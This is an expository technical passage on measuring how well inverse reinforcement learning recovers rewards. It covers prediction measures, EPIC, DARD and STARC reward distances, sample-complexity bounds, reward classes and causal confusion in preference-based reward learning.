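Prediction measures don't require the true reward, which makes them the usual choice for experiments on people. *Accuracy at predicting actions* can mean how often the model's most likely action is the one the agent takes, or how much probability the model gives to the agent's actions on average. The two can rank estimates differently. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, and so chooses a 73% of the time, b 27% of the time and c almost never. The most likely action under estimate B is a, which matches the person's choice 73% of the time. Under estimate A it is b, which matches only 27% of the time. But estimate A does better on average log loss, scoring 1.04 to B's 3.00 (the true reward scores 0.58). B does badly because it gives b a probability of about one in 30,000, when the person chooses b 27% of the time.

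A method can predict behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation predicts behaviour just as well as the correct one. This problem can also affect real methods. In one study of simulated agents, the method that best predicted actions was the least accurate at recovering the reward.

*Held-out agreement* is the share of human comparisons, not used in training, that the inferred reward predicts correctly. Developers also use it in benchmarks for the reward models behind chat assistants. Suppose the person never makes mistakes, and two inferred rewards, A and B, each predict two of three comparisons correctly. They get the same score, even though A only misorders two nearly equal options, while B ranks a worthless option above a good one.

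Noise in the person's answers helps distinguish A from B. If the person compares options with β = 1, they choose a over b only 52% of the time but b over c 71% of the time. Even the true reward then predicts only 66% of answers, while A predicts 64% and B 52%. A's score is therefore close to the best possible, although it looks poor to someone who expects a maximum of 100%. The mix of pairs also affects the score. If only one question in twenty compares b with c, and the person makes no mistakes, B's agreement rises to 95%.

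In a study with a robot arm that serves drinks, the result depended on the measure of success. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, compared two ways of asking 18 people which of two movements they preferred. One was a slider for showing how strongly they preferred one movement, and the other was a choice between "the first", "the second" and "about equal". The slider gave significantly better predictions of their later answers, but people did not rate the robot's final movements significantly differently. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions were enough to find a movement that people liked, but not enough to rank the movements they liked less.

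Simulations also show that good and bad methods get nearly the same predictive score when answers are very noisy. A model that allows for noise spreads its probability widely, so a wrong prediction lowers its score only slightly.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

The measures so far either penalise harmless differences or miss harmful ones that have not yet affected behaviour. Since 2020, researchers have developed distances between reward functions that address both problems without training a policy. Each is a *pseudometric*. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, this means that two numerically different functions can have a distance of zero, which is desirable when they lead to the same optimal policies.

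The calculation first *canonicalises* each reward, replacing it with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It then *normalises* each result by dividing it by its size, which removes the scale, and compares the two normalised rewards.

With a single decision among three options, canonicalising just means subtracting the average, so the true reward becomes 0.37, 0.27 and −0.63. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced, then carries out the last two steps together. It takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

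$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Estimate A has a distance of 0.09 and B has 0.82. After option a sells out, A's distance falls to 0 and B's rises to 1, the maximum. B had the better policy on the full menu but the larger distance, because the distance depends on how an estimate ranks every option, including those the assistant does not yet need to choose between.

When decisions follow one another, canonicalising takes more work. EPIC uses

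$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S and S′ are states drawn independently of each other and A is a randomly drawn action. If shaping makes a state look more valuable, it lowers the reward for leaving that state. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and adds γ times the average for leaving s′, so the effect cancels. The last term removes constant shifts.

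Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on the true reward lost by a policy π̂ that is optimal for the inferred reward:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16K\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

K measures how well the transitions used to calculate the distance cover those the two optimal policies make. If a policy makes a transition with probability 1 and the sample contains it with probability 1/3, K is at least 3. The limit on the loss holds even in environments the experimenter has not seen, if the coverage condition holds there, and it implies that the loss falls to zero as the distance does. But it is too loose to certify a particular estimate. For A, with K = 3 and no future rewards to discount, the limit is more than 3, although the largest possible loss is 1.

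Skalse and colleagues argue that the limit should be relative to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. A reward function can have very large values for moves that never happen, which makes ‖R‖ and the limit very large even when the best and worst policies differ very little. They prove that no limit relative to this difference can hold for EPIC. They also show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

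Learned rewards cause a more practical problem. Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it asks for the reward of moves that cannot happen, such as jumping from the first square of the café street straight into the café. A learned reward function has never seen such a move and returns an arbitrary number. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws the next states from a model of the environment:

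$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The final term can still pair two states that do not follow each other, but they are close together. The compare step is the same as EPIC's.

In a simulated robot-arm task, a policy trained on a reward learned from ratings of individual moves scored 82.3, nearly matching the 82.4 from the true reward. A policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored only 32.8. EPIC, computed on random movements, gave the worse reward a slightly smaller distance from the true reward than the better one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly gave it a larger distance (0.064 against 0.050). But Wulfe and colleagues did not prove any limit on the loss for DARD, and the method relies on the environment staying much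 the same after training. They also found that DARD works badly when all the moves available at a given moment earn nearly the same reward, as in robotics tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then obscures the differences.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to have the missing guarantees. Its canonicalise step also removes another harmless difference, the way a reward is divided among the chance outcomes of an action. The simplest version picks any fixed policy π, works out its value V^π under the reward in question, and computes

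$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

with S′ drawn from the outcomes that can really occur. On the café street, if π is the policy of always stepping forward, the reward of the walker who wants coffee turns into exactly that of the walker who only dislikes standing still, whose own canonical form is unchanged. The distance between the two is therefore zero.

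For any STARC distance d there is a constant U such that, whenever the inferred reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

This covers every pair of policies, including the optimal ones. There is also a matching lower limit, so if the distance is large, trusting the inferred reward would lose a lot of true reward for some pair of policies. In the three-option example, with scale and distance both measured by the ordinary (L₂) length of a list, the STARC distance is 0.18 for A and 1.63 for B, out of a maximum of 2. If policies may choose at random, trusting A could lose at most 19% of the range in true reward between the best and worst policies. For B the figure is 99%, because B gives the same average reward to always choosing c as to choosing a nine times in ten and b otherwise.

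Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can have such a lower limit in arbitrary environments, because in some environments actions make no difference, so no mistake does any harm. The results are compatible because a STARC distance applies to one specified environment. An experimenter who expects the environment to change has to recalculate the distance for the new one.

In randomly generated problems with 32 states and four actions, Skalse and colleagues compared over 49,000 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and the true reward lost was 0.78 for EPIC and for DARD, and 0.86 for STARC. DARD probably had no advantage over EPIC here because these rewards had defined values for every move, possible or not, so EPIC didn't depend on unreliable guesses. When size and distance were measured differently, EPIC's canonical form gave a correlation of only 0.05.

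In large environments, experimenters have to estimate STARC distances from samples, and noise inflates the estimates. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose actual distance was 0, and 1.71 between a reward and its exact opposite. These estimates are good enough to rank rewards, but not to decide whether a reward has passed a fixed threshold.

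### Low training error and bad policies

All the measures that average over data can miss a large error on a rare option. Suppose option a makes up 60% of the training examples, b 39.9% and c 0.1%, and an estimate is exactly right about a and b but puts c at 1.1 when its true value is 0. The estimate's average squared error on the training distribution is 0.0012, about an eighth of estimate A's, but an assistant that optimises it picks c every time and receives no reward. Testing on fresh examples from the same source is unlikely to expose the error, since a sample of 100 leaves out c about nine times in ten.

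Optimisation makes this worse than ordinary prediction error, because it searches for whatever the estimate rates highest, and that includes rare options that the estimate overrates. A short calculation gives the conditions under which low error would be enough. Let ε be the average absolute error on the training distribution, and p(x) the share of training examples that show option x. The error on x can then be as large as ε/p(x). If the truly best option is x\* and the assistant picks x̂, then

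$$R(x^*)-R(\hat x) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p(x^*)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{p(\hat x)}$$

If every option makes up at least one in a thousand examples, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. If an option never appears in the data, no training error is low enough to guarantee that. The guarantee in the EPIC result weakens in the same way, because its constant K grows without limit as moves that the policies make become rarer in the sample.

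Reward distances can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward of a maze everywhere except near a decoy spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. On data from a randomly moving agent, the EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward was only 0.017. A learned reward was farther away, at 0.036, but policies trained on it scored −5.5, nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. On data from an expert, Mirage's distance was even more misleading, at 0.00005, because an expert has no reason to go near the decoy. A mixture of random and expert movements got around the wall and strayed from the goal often enough to raise the distance to 0.397.

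A tester can improve any of these measures by choosing data that covers the states a policy might reach if the reward were wrong. Skalse and colleagues note that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate on the test set's distribution, and that optimising the reward moves the agent away from that distribution.

### Matching the measure to the claim

The scores for A and B below use the same assumptions as the examples above.

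| Claim | Suitable measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's confidence in the true reward is justified | Log loss, with equivalent rewards grouped | Needs probabilities | Needs probabilities |
| The estimated values are right on a known scale | Squared parameter distance | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| The relative weights are right | Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| An assistant would behave well here | Normalised return in the same environment | 0.73 | 1 |
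| An assistant would behave well after a given change | Normalised return in the changed environment (a removed) | 1 | −1 |
| The model predicts what the agent will do | Average log loss on new actions | 1.04 | 3.00 |
| The model predicts people's judgements | Held-out agreement, reported beside the best achievable (66%) | 64% | 52% |
| The reward ranks all policies correctly in a known environment | STARC distance | 0.18 | 1.63 |
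| The reward is close to the truth whatever the environment | EPIC distance, if its values for impossible moves are reliable | 0.09 | 0.82 |

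## How much data recovery takes

Whichever measure an experimenter picks, the score depends on how much behaviour the method has seen. If the behavioural model is right, the estimate gets closer to its target as data accumulate. (If the model is wrong, it converges just as smoothly on a wrong answer.)

In the earlier café street example, the walker on the third square steps 71% of the time when β = 1 and the true cost is 1 per moment. An observer who knows β can estimate the cost from how often the walker steps. The typical error in that estimate after n choices is about 2.45/√n, which is 0.25 after 100 choices and 0.12 after 400. The observer needs about 2,300 choices to have a 95% chance of estimating the cost to within 10%.

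### Fast and slow rates

Halving an error takes four times as much data if the error shrinks as 1/√n, but only twice as much if it shrinks as 1/n. Some of the difference between published rates arises only because some results give the error and others give the squared error. For example, the walker's squared error is 6/n, which looks like a fast rate but describes the same estimates, whose error shrinks as 1/√n.

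One real difference is that the observer's predictions improve faster than the estimated cost does. Log loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so halving the error in the estimated cost cuts the excess log loss to about a quarter. After n observed choices, log loss exceeds its best possible value by an average of about 1/(2n) per choice.

Choosing the right policy takes the least data, because the chance of seeing more waits than steps shrinks exponentially with the number of choices observed. After 50 choices, that chance is below 1%, but the estimated cost is still uncertain by about 0.7 either way.

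The amount of data also depends on how noisy the agent's choices are. To estimate the cost to within 10%, the observer needs about 190,000 choices at β = 0.1, because the walker chooses almost at random. The number falls to about 900 at β = 2.7, then rises to about 38,000 at β = 10, because the observer estimates the cost from the walker's mistakes, and the walker now waits only once in 8,000 choices.

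### Seeing every state

If an optimal agent always takes the same action in a given state, it needs to be observed there only once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses this to bound the data that its method needs. The method returns the *centroid*, or average, of a bounded part of the feasible reward set. For such an agent, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the agent's action and 0 to the others in every state the agent visits.

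Let p be the chance that a single trajectory passes through the state the agent visits least often, and let S be the number of states it visits. The chance that N trajectories all miss a given state is at most (1 − p)^N. Adding this up over all the states gives

$$S(1-p)^N \le S e^{-pN} \le \delta \quad\text{whenever}\quad N \ge \frac{\ln(S/\delta)}{p}$$

With S = 100, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is ln(2,000)/0.01, or about 760 trajectories. The theorem also requires each trajectory to have at least as many steps as there are states, so the observer records at least 76,000 actions.

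The number of trajectories needed depends mostly on how rare the rarest state is. If a state appears in one trajectory in 100, seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes about 300 trajectories. Seeing all of a hundred such states with the same probability takes only two and a half times as many, and reducing the chance of missing any of them from 5% to 0.5% raises the number to 990. But if the rarest state appears in one trajectory in 1,000, the number rises to 7,600, even with a 5% chance of failure.

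Noisy agents need far more data, because the observer has to estimate how often they take each action. For the maximum-causal-entropy model, the centroid is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the action's probability. To estimate it to within ε everywhere, Lazzati and Metelli prove that it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{16\,\ln^2(4SA/\delta)}{p\,\varepsilon^2\,\pi_{\min}}$$

trajectories, where A is the number of actions and π_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action. The ε² gives the familiar 1/√n rate. With four actions, π_min = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the formula asks for 344 million trajectories. A rough calculation with the normal distribution gives about 2.8 million: 28,000 visits to a state that appears once in 100 trajectories. Bounds of this kind are better guides to how the requirement grows than to how much data to collect.

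The centroid also differs from the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy optimised for the exact centroid is optimal for the true reward in the original environment, but such a policy can fail in a changed environment. On the café street with roadworks, for example, the walker should now wait, but the centroid still rewards stepping forward, however many trajectories the observer has seen. The paper's simulations, on a 10 × 10 grid, assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy, so they show how the centroid performs in new environments but not how fast the estimate improves with more data.

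### Rewards built from known features

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the observer can learn about all states at once. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses this case for agents that follow the maximum-causal-entropy model over a fixed number of moves. In the simplest setting, with β = 1, a correct model and actions whose outcomes involve no chance, the average error for large n is

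$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\big] \approx \frac{d}{n}$$

where n is the number of trajectories, θ lists the true weights, θ̂ lists the estimated ones, and H measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the truth. The main theorem gives a similar limit for finite samples, with high probability, once n is large enough. A matching lower limit shows that no other method can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors in this setting.

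Coverage enters the bound through the curvature H, rather than through the numbers of states and actions or a requirement that the agent visit every state. A feature that hardly affects the observed behaviour has low curvature, so a large error in its weight adds little to the weighted squared error. In the walker example, with one unknown cost, the weighted squared error is 1/n, but H is only 0.17, so the ordinary squared error is about 6/n. For a feature with a curvature of 0.001, it would be 1,000/n. An experimenter who needs the weights themselves, perhaps to use them elsewhere, therefore needs more data when the curvature is low.

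The weighted error is the relevant one for predictions in the same environment. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here the excess log loss per trajectory, is about d/(2n), which is 0.005 with d = 10 features and n = 1,000 trajectories. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the fitted policy's average return differs from the agent's by at most about 5% of the range of possible returns, whatever reward the experimenter uses to score them. Halving the KL divergence takes twice as much data, and halving this bound on the return difference takes four times as much.

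Earlier analyses guaranteed only a 1/√n rate for the excess loss, and their bounds grew with the square of the number of moves. The number of moves matters less in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It affects the guarantee through the largest feature totals a trajectory can accumulate and, where outcomes involve chance, through the amount of data needed before the fast rate applies. Chance also adds noise to the estimate, because the method matches average feature counts, which a few lucky trajectories can shift. Fitting the likelihood of the actions directly would avoid this noise but make the optimisation problem non-convex, so a computer might not find the best fit. It is not yet known whether any method can be both efficient with data and practical to compute. The paper reports no experiments.

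### Rewards without known features

Without a list of features, the observer has to estimate the agent's policy first and then turn it into a reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* studies a method that does this from one long record of N steps. It fits the policy by maximum likelihood and uses least squares to select one reward from the feasible set. If the true policy belongs to a family with D adjustable numbers, then, leaving out logarithms,

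$$\lVert \hat R - R_{\mathrm{LS}}\rVert^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{D\,\tau}{\beta^2 N}$$

where R_LS is the least-squares reward for the true policy, and the average error counts states and actions in proportion to how often the agent visits them. For a table of probabilities covering 100 states and four actions, D is 300. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the agent's position stops depending on where it started. If τ is 50, a record of 10,000 steps is worth about as much as 200 independent observations.

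Unusually, the bound has no term that grows with the discount factor, because the least-squares step is a projection and a projection cannot increase an error. But this assumes the observer can compute the projection exactly, which requires knowing the transitions and how often the agent visits each state. The paper also gives a method that needs only data, including a second record of the same length. That method's bound has a term containing 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 when γ = 0.9.

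The error shrinks more slowly if the observer assumes only that action values vary smoothly across a continuous space of states. With d dimensions and a smoothness of q (roughly, the number of times the function can be differentiated), the squared error shrinks as N^(−2q/(2q+d)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. For q = 2, halving the ordinary error takes eight times the data in two dimensions and 128 times in ten. A lower bound with the same exponent applies to every method, even one that is given the right reward among those related by potential shaping. Assuming a specific form for the reward therefore greatly reduces the data needed, provided that the assumption is correct.

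*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes the ambiguity in a different way. Its method, GenPQR, requires an outside fact about the reward in each state, such as that doing nothing earns zero. A classifier estimates the probability of each action, and repeated regressions estimate long-run values from those probabilities. Subtracting the long-run value of the reference action ("doing nothing") from that of every other action gives the reward. With n observed moves, the error is at most of the order of

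$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{d_Q}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{\pi_{\min}\,n}}\right)$$

where d_Q and d_π measure the flexibility of the regression and the classifier. This is a 1/√n rate for the reward itself, with several expensive multipliers. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by ten, so keeping the same guarantee takes 100 times the data. C measures coverage. Other things being equal, it doubles if the agent takes the reference action half as often, and the data requirement then quadruples. The remaining term, ε, is the error that comes from using a family of functions that cannot represent the long-run values, and more data do not reduce it.

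*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* cites other work on estimating the feasible reward set as a whole, which none of the bounds above cover. That work includes lower limits on the number of samples needed when the observer can query a simulator of the environment. For noisy agents, the formula of Cao and colleagues builds the set from the policy and the transitions, so the precision of the set depends on how precisely the observer has estimated those two, at least for values of the free function v within a fixed range.

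The table compares the four results for the reward or policy each one targets.

| Result | What the rate describes | Extra data needed to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Lazzati and Metelli, optimal agent | Chance that the centroid is not exactly right | ln 2/p more trajectories (69 in the example) halve it |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | KL divergence of the policy and squared error of the weights | Twice the trajectories halve either |
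| *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, simple policies | Squared error of the least-squares reward | Twice the steps halve it |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* | Error of the reward, given the outside fact | Four times the moves halve the part that depends on data |

### Comparisons between two options

A comparison is a one-step decision problem in which the pair offered is the starting state and the two options are the actions, so standard large-sample theory gives a similar rate. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the curvature-weighted squared error in the estimated weights is about d/n after n comparisons.

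The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on which pairs people see. Suppose the true difference in reward between two options is 1, so that people pick the better one 73% of the time. Estimating that difference to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,000 comparisons. If the difference is 5, people pick the better option 99.3% of the time, and the same precision takes about 58,000. When one option is much better, a few comparisons usually show which one it is, but measuring the size of the difference takes many more.

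Coverage depends on the differences between the paired options. If every fast route in the data is noisy and every slow route is quiet, the answers can be used to estimate what people think of fast, noisy routes, but not how much speed and quiet each matter to them. The estimate can predict new answers about similar pairs very well and still be far off about a fast, quiet route. An optimiser may then choose such a route because its reward is overestimated, as with the rare option described earlier. Ranking options by the low end of their plausible rewards reduces this risk, but means passing over some good ones.

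### Measuring a rate

In a simulation, an experimenter can measure the rate directly. If the error follows a power law, error = K/nˢ, then

$$\ln(\text{error}) = \ln K - s \ln n$$

so a plot of error against sample size, with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line with slope −s. The experimenter picks sample sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800, generates many fresh datasets at each size, and fits a line to the average errors. For the walker, the errors of 0.245 at 100 choices and 0.123 at 400 give a slope of ln(0.123/0.245)/ln 4, or −0.5. Squared errors would give −1, so a reported slope means nothing until the reader knows which error the experimenter plotted.

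In about 3% of runs with ten choices, the walker never waits, and the estimated cost is infinite. That makes the average error infinite too, so the experimenter has to cap the estimates or plot the median. The slope also varies by chance: with 100 runs at each of two sample sizes, one ten times the other, its 95% interval extends about 0.09 either way if the errors are normally distributed.

The hardest problem is error that remains no matter how large the sample is. An experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows its effect. The simulated agent had 20 actions, and GenPQR learned from a fixed set of 2,500 trajectories. The outside fact was the average reward in each state, which the method estimated from a separate sample of states and noisy rewards. The experimenters varied only the size of that second sample and averaged results over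 100 runs.

| Trajectories in the second sample | Mean squared error of the reward | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.452 | |
| 250 | 0.319 | −0.38 |
| 500 | 0.259 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.234 | −0.15 |
| 2,500 | 0.217 | −0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.210 | −0.05 |

The slope gets flatter because the second sample cannot correct errors that come from the first. An experimenter can subtract an estimated floor before fitting the line, but the slope then depends heavily on that estimate. Between the first and last rows, a floor of 0.19 gives a slope of −0.66, and a floor of 0.205 gives −1.00. The last row's 95% interval is ±0.026, which is too wide to tell which floor is right. Reducing the other sources of error and running the test again is safer. When the experimenters gave GenPQR the true policy and the true average rewards, the squared error fell to 0.097, so more than half of the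 final 0.210 came from estimating them.

### How measured errors compare with the bounds

Of the four papers, only the GenPQR paper reports how far the recovered rewards were from the true ones at different sample sizes. In its main comparison, the states had five dimensions, the agent could choose from five actions, and each trajectory lasted ten moves. The experimenters ran GenPQR and DeepPQR 100 times each in every setting. DeepPQR is an earlier method that learns long-run values only from moves in which the agent took the reference action.

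GenPQR's mean squared error fell from 0.91 with 200 trajectories to 0.76 with 1,000, a log-log slope of −0.11 (95% interval roughly −0.21 to −0.01). DeepPQR's error fell from 2.60 to 1.48 over the same range, a slope of −0.35. If GenPQR's error had shrunk as 1/n, it would have fallen to 0.18. The paper also reports errors of 0.60 and 0.70 with 2,500 trajectories, but the agent took the reference action more often in that setting, so those results should not be used to estimate the same slopes.

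These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives an upper bound on the error and allows for floors. The number of regressions may create one such floor. Each round multiplies the effect of the starting guess by γ, and the experiments used eight rounds with γ = 0.9. Up to 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the initial error in the long-run values could therefore remain, regardless of the number of trajectories. The theorem's 1/√n rate assumes that the number of rounds grows with the data.

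The method of estimating the policy also affected GenPQR's error. The main comparison used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In a separate test with 1,000 trajectories and a more common reference action, replacing that method with a simple classifier cut the squared error by 41%, from 0.63 to 0.37. In the main comparison, using five times as many trajectories cut the error by only 16%.

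## Choosing the class of preferences to search

The experimenter has to choose the class of preferences to search before any data arrive, and extra data cannot correct the estimate if that class leaves out the true reward. A larger class is more likely to include the true reward, but it needs more observations and also contains many wrong rewards that fit the same data.

### Tables, weighted sums and neural networks

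The simplest class is a table with one value per state. It can represent any preference about states, but not one about actions, such as a dislike of standing still. Tables need a lot of data because observing one state gives no information about the others. A table is a weighted sum with one feature per state, so the d/n rate for weighted sums applies. A table for 100 squares therefore needs about 25 times as much data as a list of four features to reach the same curvature-weighted error.

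Weighted sums of named features take far less data to learn than classes with more parameters. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. Its objective has three features, which are the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its closeness to a laptop. With only three weights to learn, a few demonstrations can be enough, and the weights also apply to positions the arm has never visited. But this class cannot represent anything the features leave out. It also cannot represent a combination, such as minding noise only at night, unless the designer adds a feature for it.

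A feature with a sensible name can also be defined unhelpfully. In a study by Bobu and colleagues, the table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup immediately. Most of the 12 participants lowered it gradually. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the right weights, but all 12 together did.

A neural network learns its own features from raw inputs such as positions and speeds, and can approximate almost any reward that depends on those inputs. This flexibility requires more data, especially when there are many inputs. Where there are no data, the network's output is close to arbitrary.

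McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested the consequences in a small environment with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The agent that generated the training comparisons rarely entered the outer room. When they trained new policies from scratch on a single network's reward, some did well but others earned almost nothing, because the network had assigned high values to places in the outer room. Averaging the rewards from five networks removed these failures, since such errors tend to cancel out. But the environment was very simple, and McKinney and colleagues do not claim that averaging would work at a larger scale.

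### Objectives that no ordinary reward expresses

Tables, weighted sums and networks normally give a reward to each moment and add the rewards up, but some preferences cannot be represented this way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of preferring a certain 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. For a single choice, an ordinary reward can represent this caution by scoring the 11 as a 9. But people's caution often depends on how much they already have. Suppose someone values a total of x at √x. With nothing in hand, they value the certain 5 at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.66, so they take the 5. With 1,000 already earned, the values are 31.702 and 31.710, so they gamble. An ordinary reward cannot produce this switch if the state does not record past earnings, because those earnings add the same amount to both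 options.

One way to let the reward depend on past events is to make the history part of the state. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) points out that the number of states can then grow exponentially with the length of the process. If each of 20 moves earns either 0 or 1, there are over a million possible histories, and filling in a table of rewards would require observations of each. Recording only the running total leaves 21 possibilities, but then the reward cannot depend on the order of events.

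Lazzati and Metelli use the running total. Their agent has an ordinary reward r for the task and a utility function U for its attitude to risk, and it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big]$$

An agent with a straight-line U is indifferent to risk, and one whose U flattens out, like the square root, is cautious. Their method infers U when the observer already knows r. They describe learning both at once as the harder and more interesting problem. Even with unlimited observations in one environment, several utility functions usually fit, and some of them predict the wrong behaviour once the transitions or rewards change. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range. If every action has a guaranteed outcome, the observer can learn nothing about U from behaviour, because every increasing U ranks guaranteed totals in the same order.

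Data efficiency also matters for other risk-sensitive methods. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that redundant demonstrations can slow learning. Their method converged faster when it chose situations likely to reveal limits of the expert's risk attitude that earlier demonstrations had not.

Besides risk, Skalse and Abate consider people who put safety strictly before speed, who care only about the lower of two rewards, or who insist on always being *able* to return to the start. They prove that when an objective combines several rewards, a single ordinary reward can rank all policies in the same order only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. A weighted sum cannot put safety strictly before speed, for example, because with any finite weight on safety, a big enough gain in speed would outweigh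 a tiny loss of safety.

This standard is demanding because it requires ranking every policy correctly. An ordinary reward can always meet the weaker requirement of making one given policy optimal, provided that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A method restricted to ordinary rewards can therefore fit such behaviour perfectly in one environment and still predict the wrong behaviour in another.

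### A missing feature and its stand-in

Suppose a walker chooses between a main road and a side street and cares only about noise. The noisy route gives the walker 2 units less reward than the quiet one, and β = 1, so the walker picks the quiet route 88% of the time. The observer's feature list records which route is the main road, but not which is noisy. In the training data, the main road is the noisy one 95% of the time. In the other 5%, a diversion has sent the traffic down the side street.

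The walker therefore takes the side street 84% of the time, and the method infers a penalty for main roads of ln(0.843/0.157), or 1.68. This reward correctly predicts 84% of new choices from the same source, while the true reward would predict 88%. Suppose the city then permanently closes the main road to cars and the traffic moves to the side street. The inferred reward still scores the side street higher every time, so it now correctly predicts 12% of the walker's choices. Collecting more data before the closure would have made the estimate of 1.68 more precise but would not have prevented this drop.

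Adding street noise to the feature list helps, but only the diversions can show whether the walker dislikes noise or main roads. Estimating the weight on noise to a given precision takes about five times as many comparisons as it would if diversions happened half the time.

### High agreement, failed policies

Researchers call this kind of mistake *causal confusion*, because the method treats something that merely accompanied the person's goal as the goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a related error in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right in training, so agents can learn to run right instead of learning to collect the coin.

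In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied causal confusion in three simulated tasks: reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They mixed random actions into an expert's behaviour to produce attempts of varying quality, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They then trained a neural network on these comparisons to predict reward, and optimised a new policy for the predicted reward.

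| Task | Training comparisons | Held-out agreement | Success with inferred reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failed policies scored higher under the inferred rewards than the policies trained on the true reward did, so poor optimisation does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backwards usually brought it closer. The network rewarded moving backwards instead of getting closer to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, faster movement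 happened to go with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the optimised arm folded up and spun.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Irrelevant features.** Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not help feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the network needed.
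- **Network size.** Larger networks did worse with 780 comparisons. With 52,326, only feeding improved steadily with size. In one comparison, a larger network's reward had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but a larger one on the situations that the optimised policy reached (0.707 against 0.598).
- **Noise.** Labelling the comparisons with a Boltzmann-rational user (β = 1) made under 3% of the labels wrong. Held-out agreement stayed high, but the policies became much worse.
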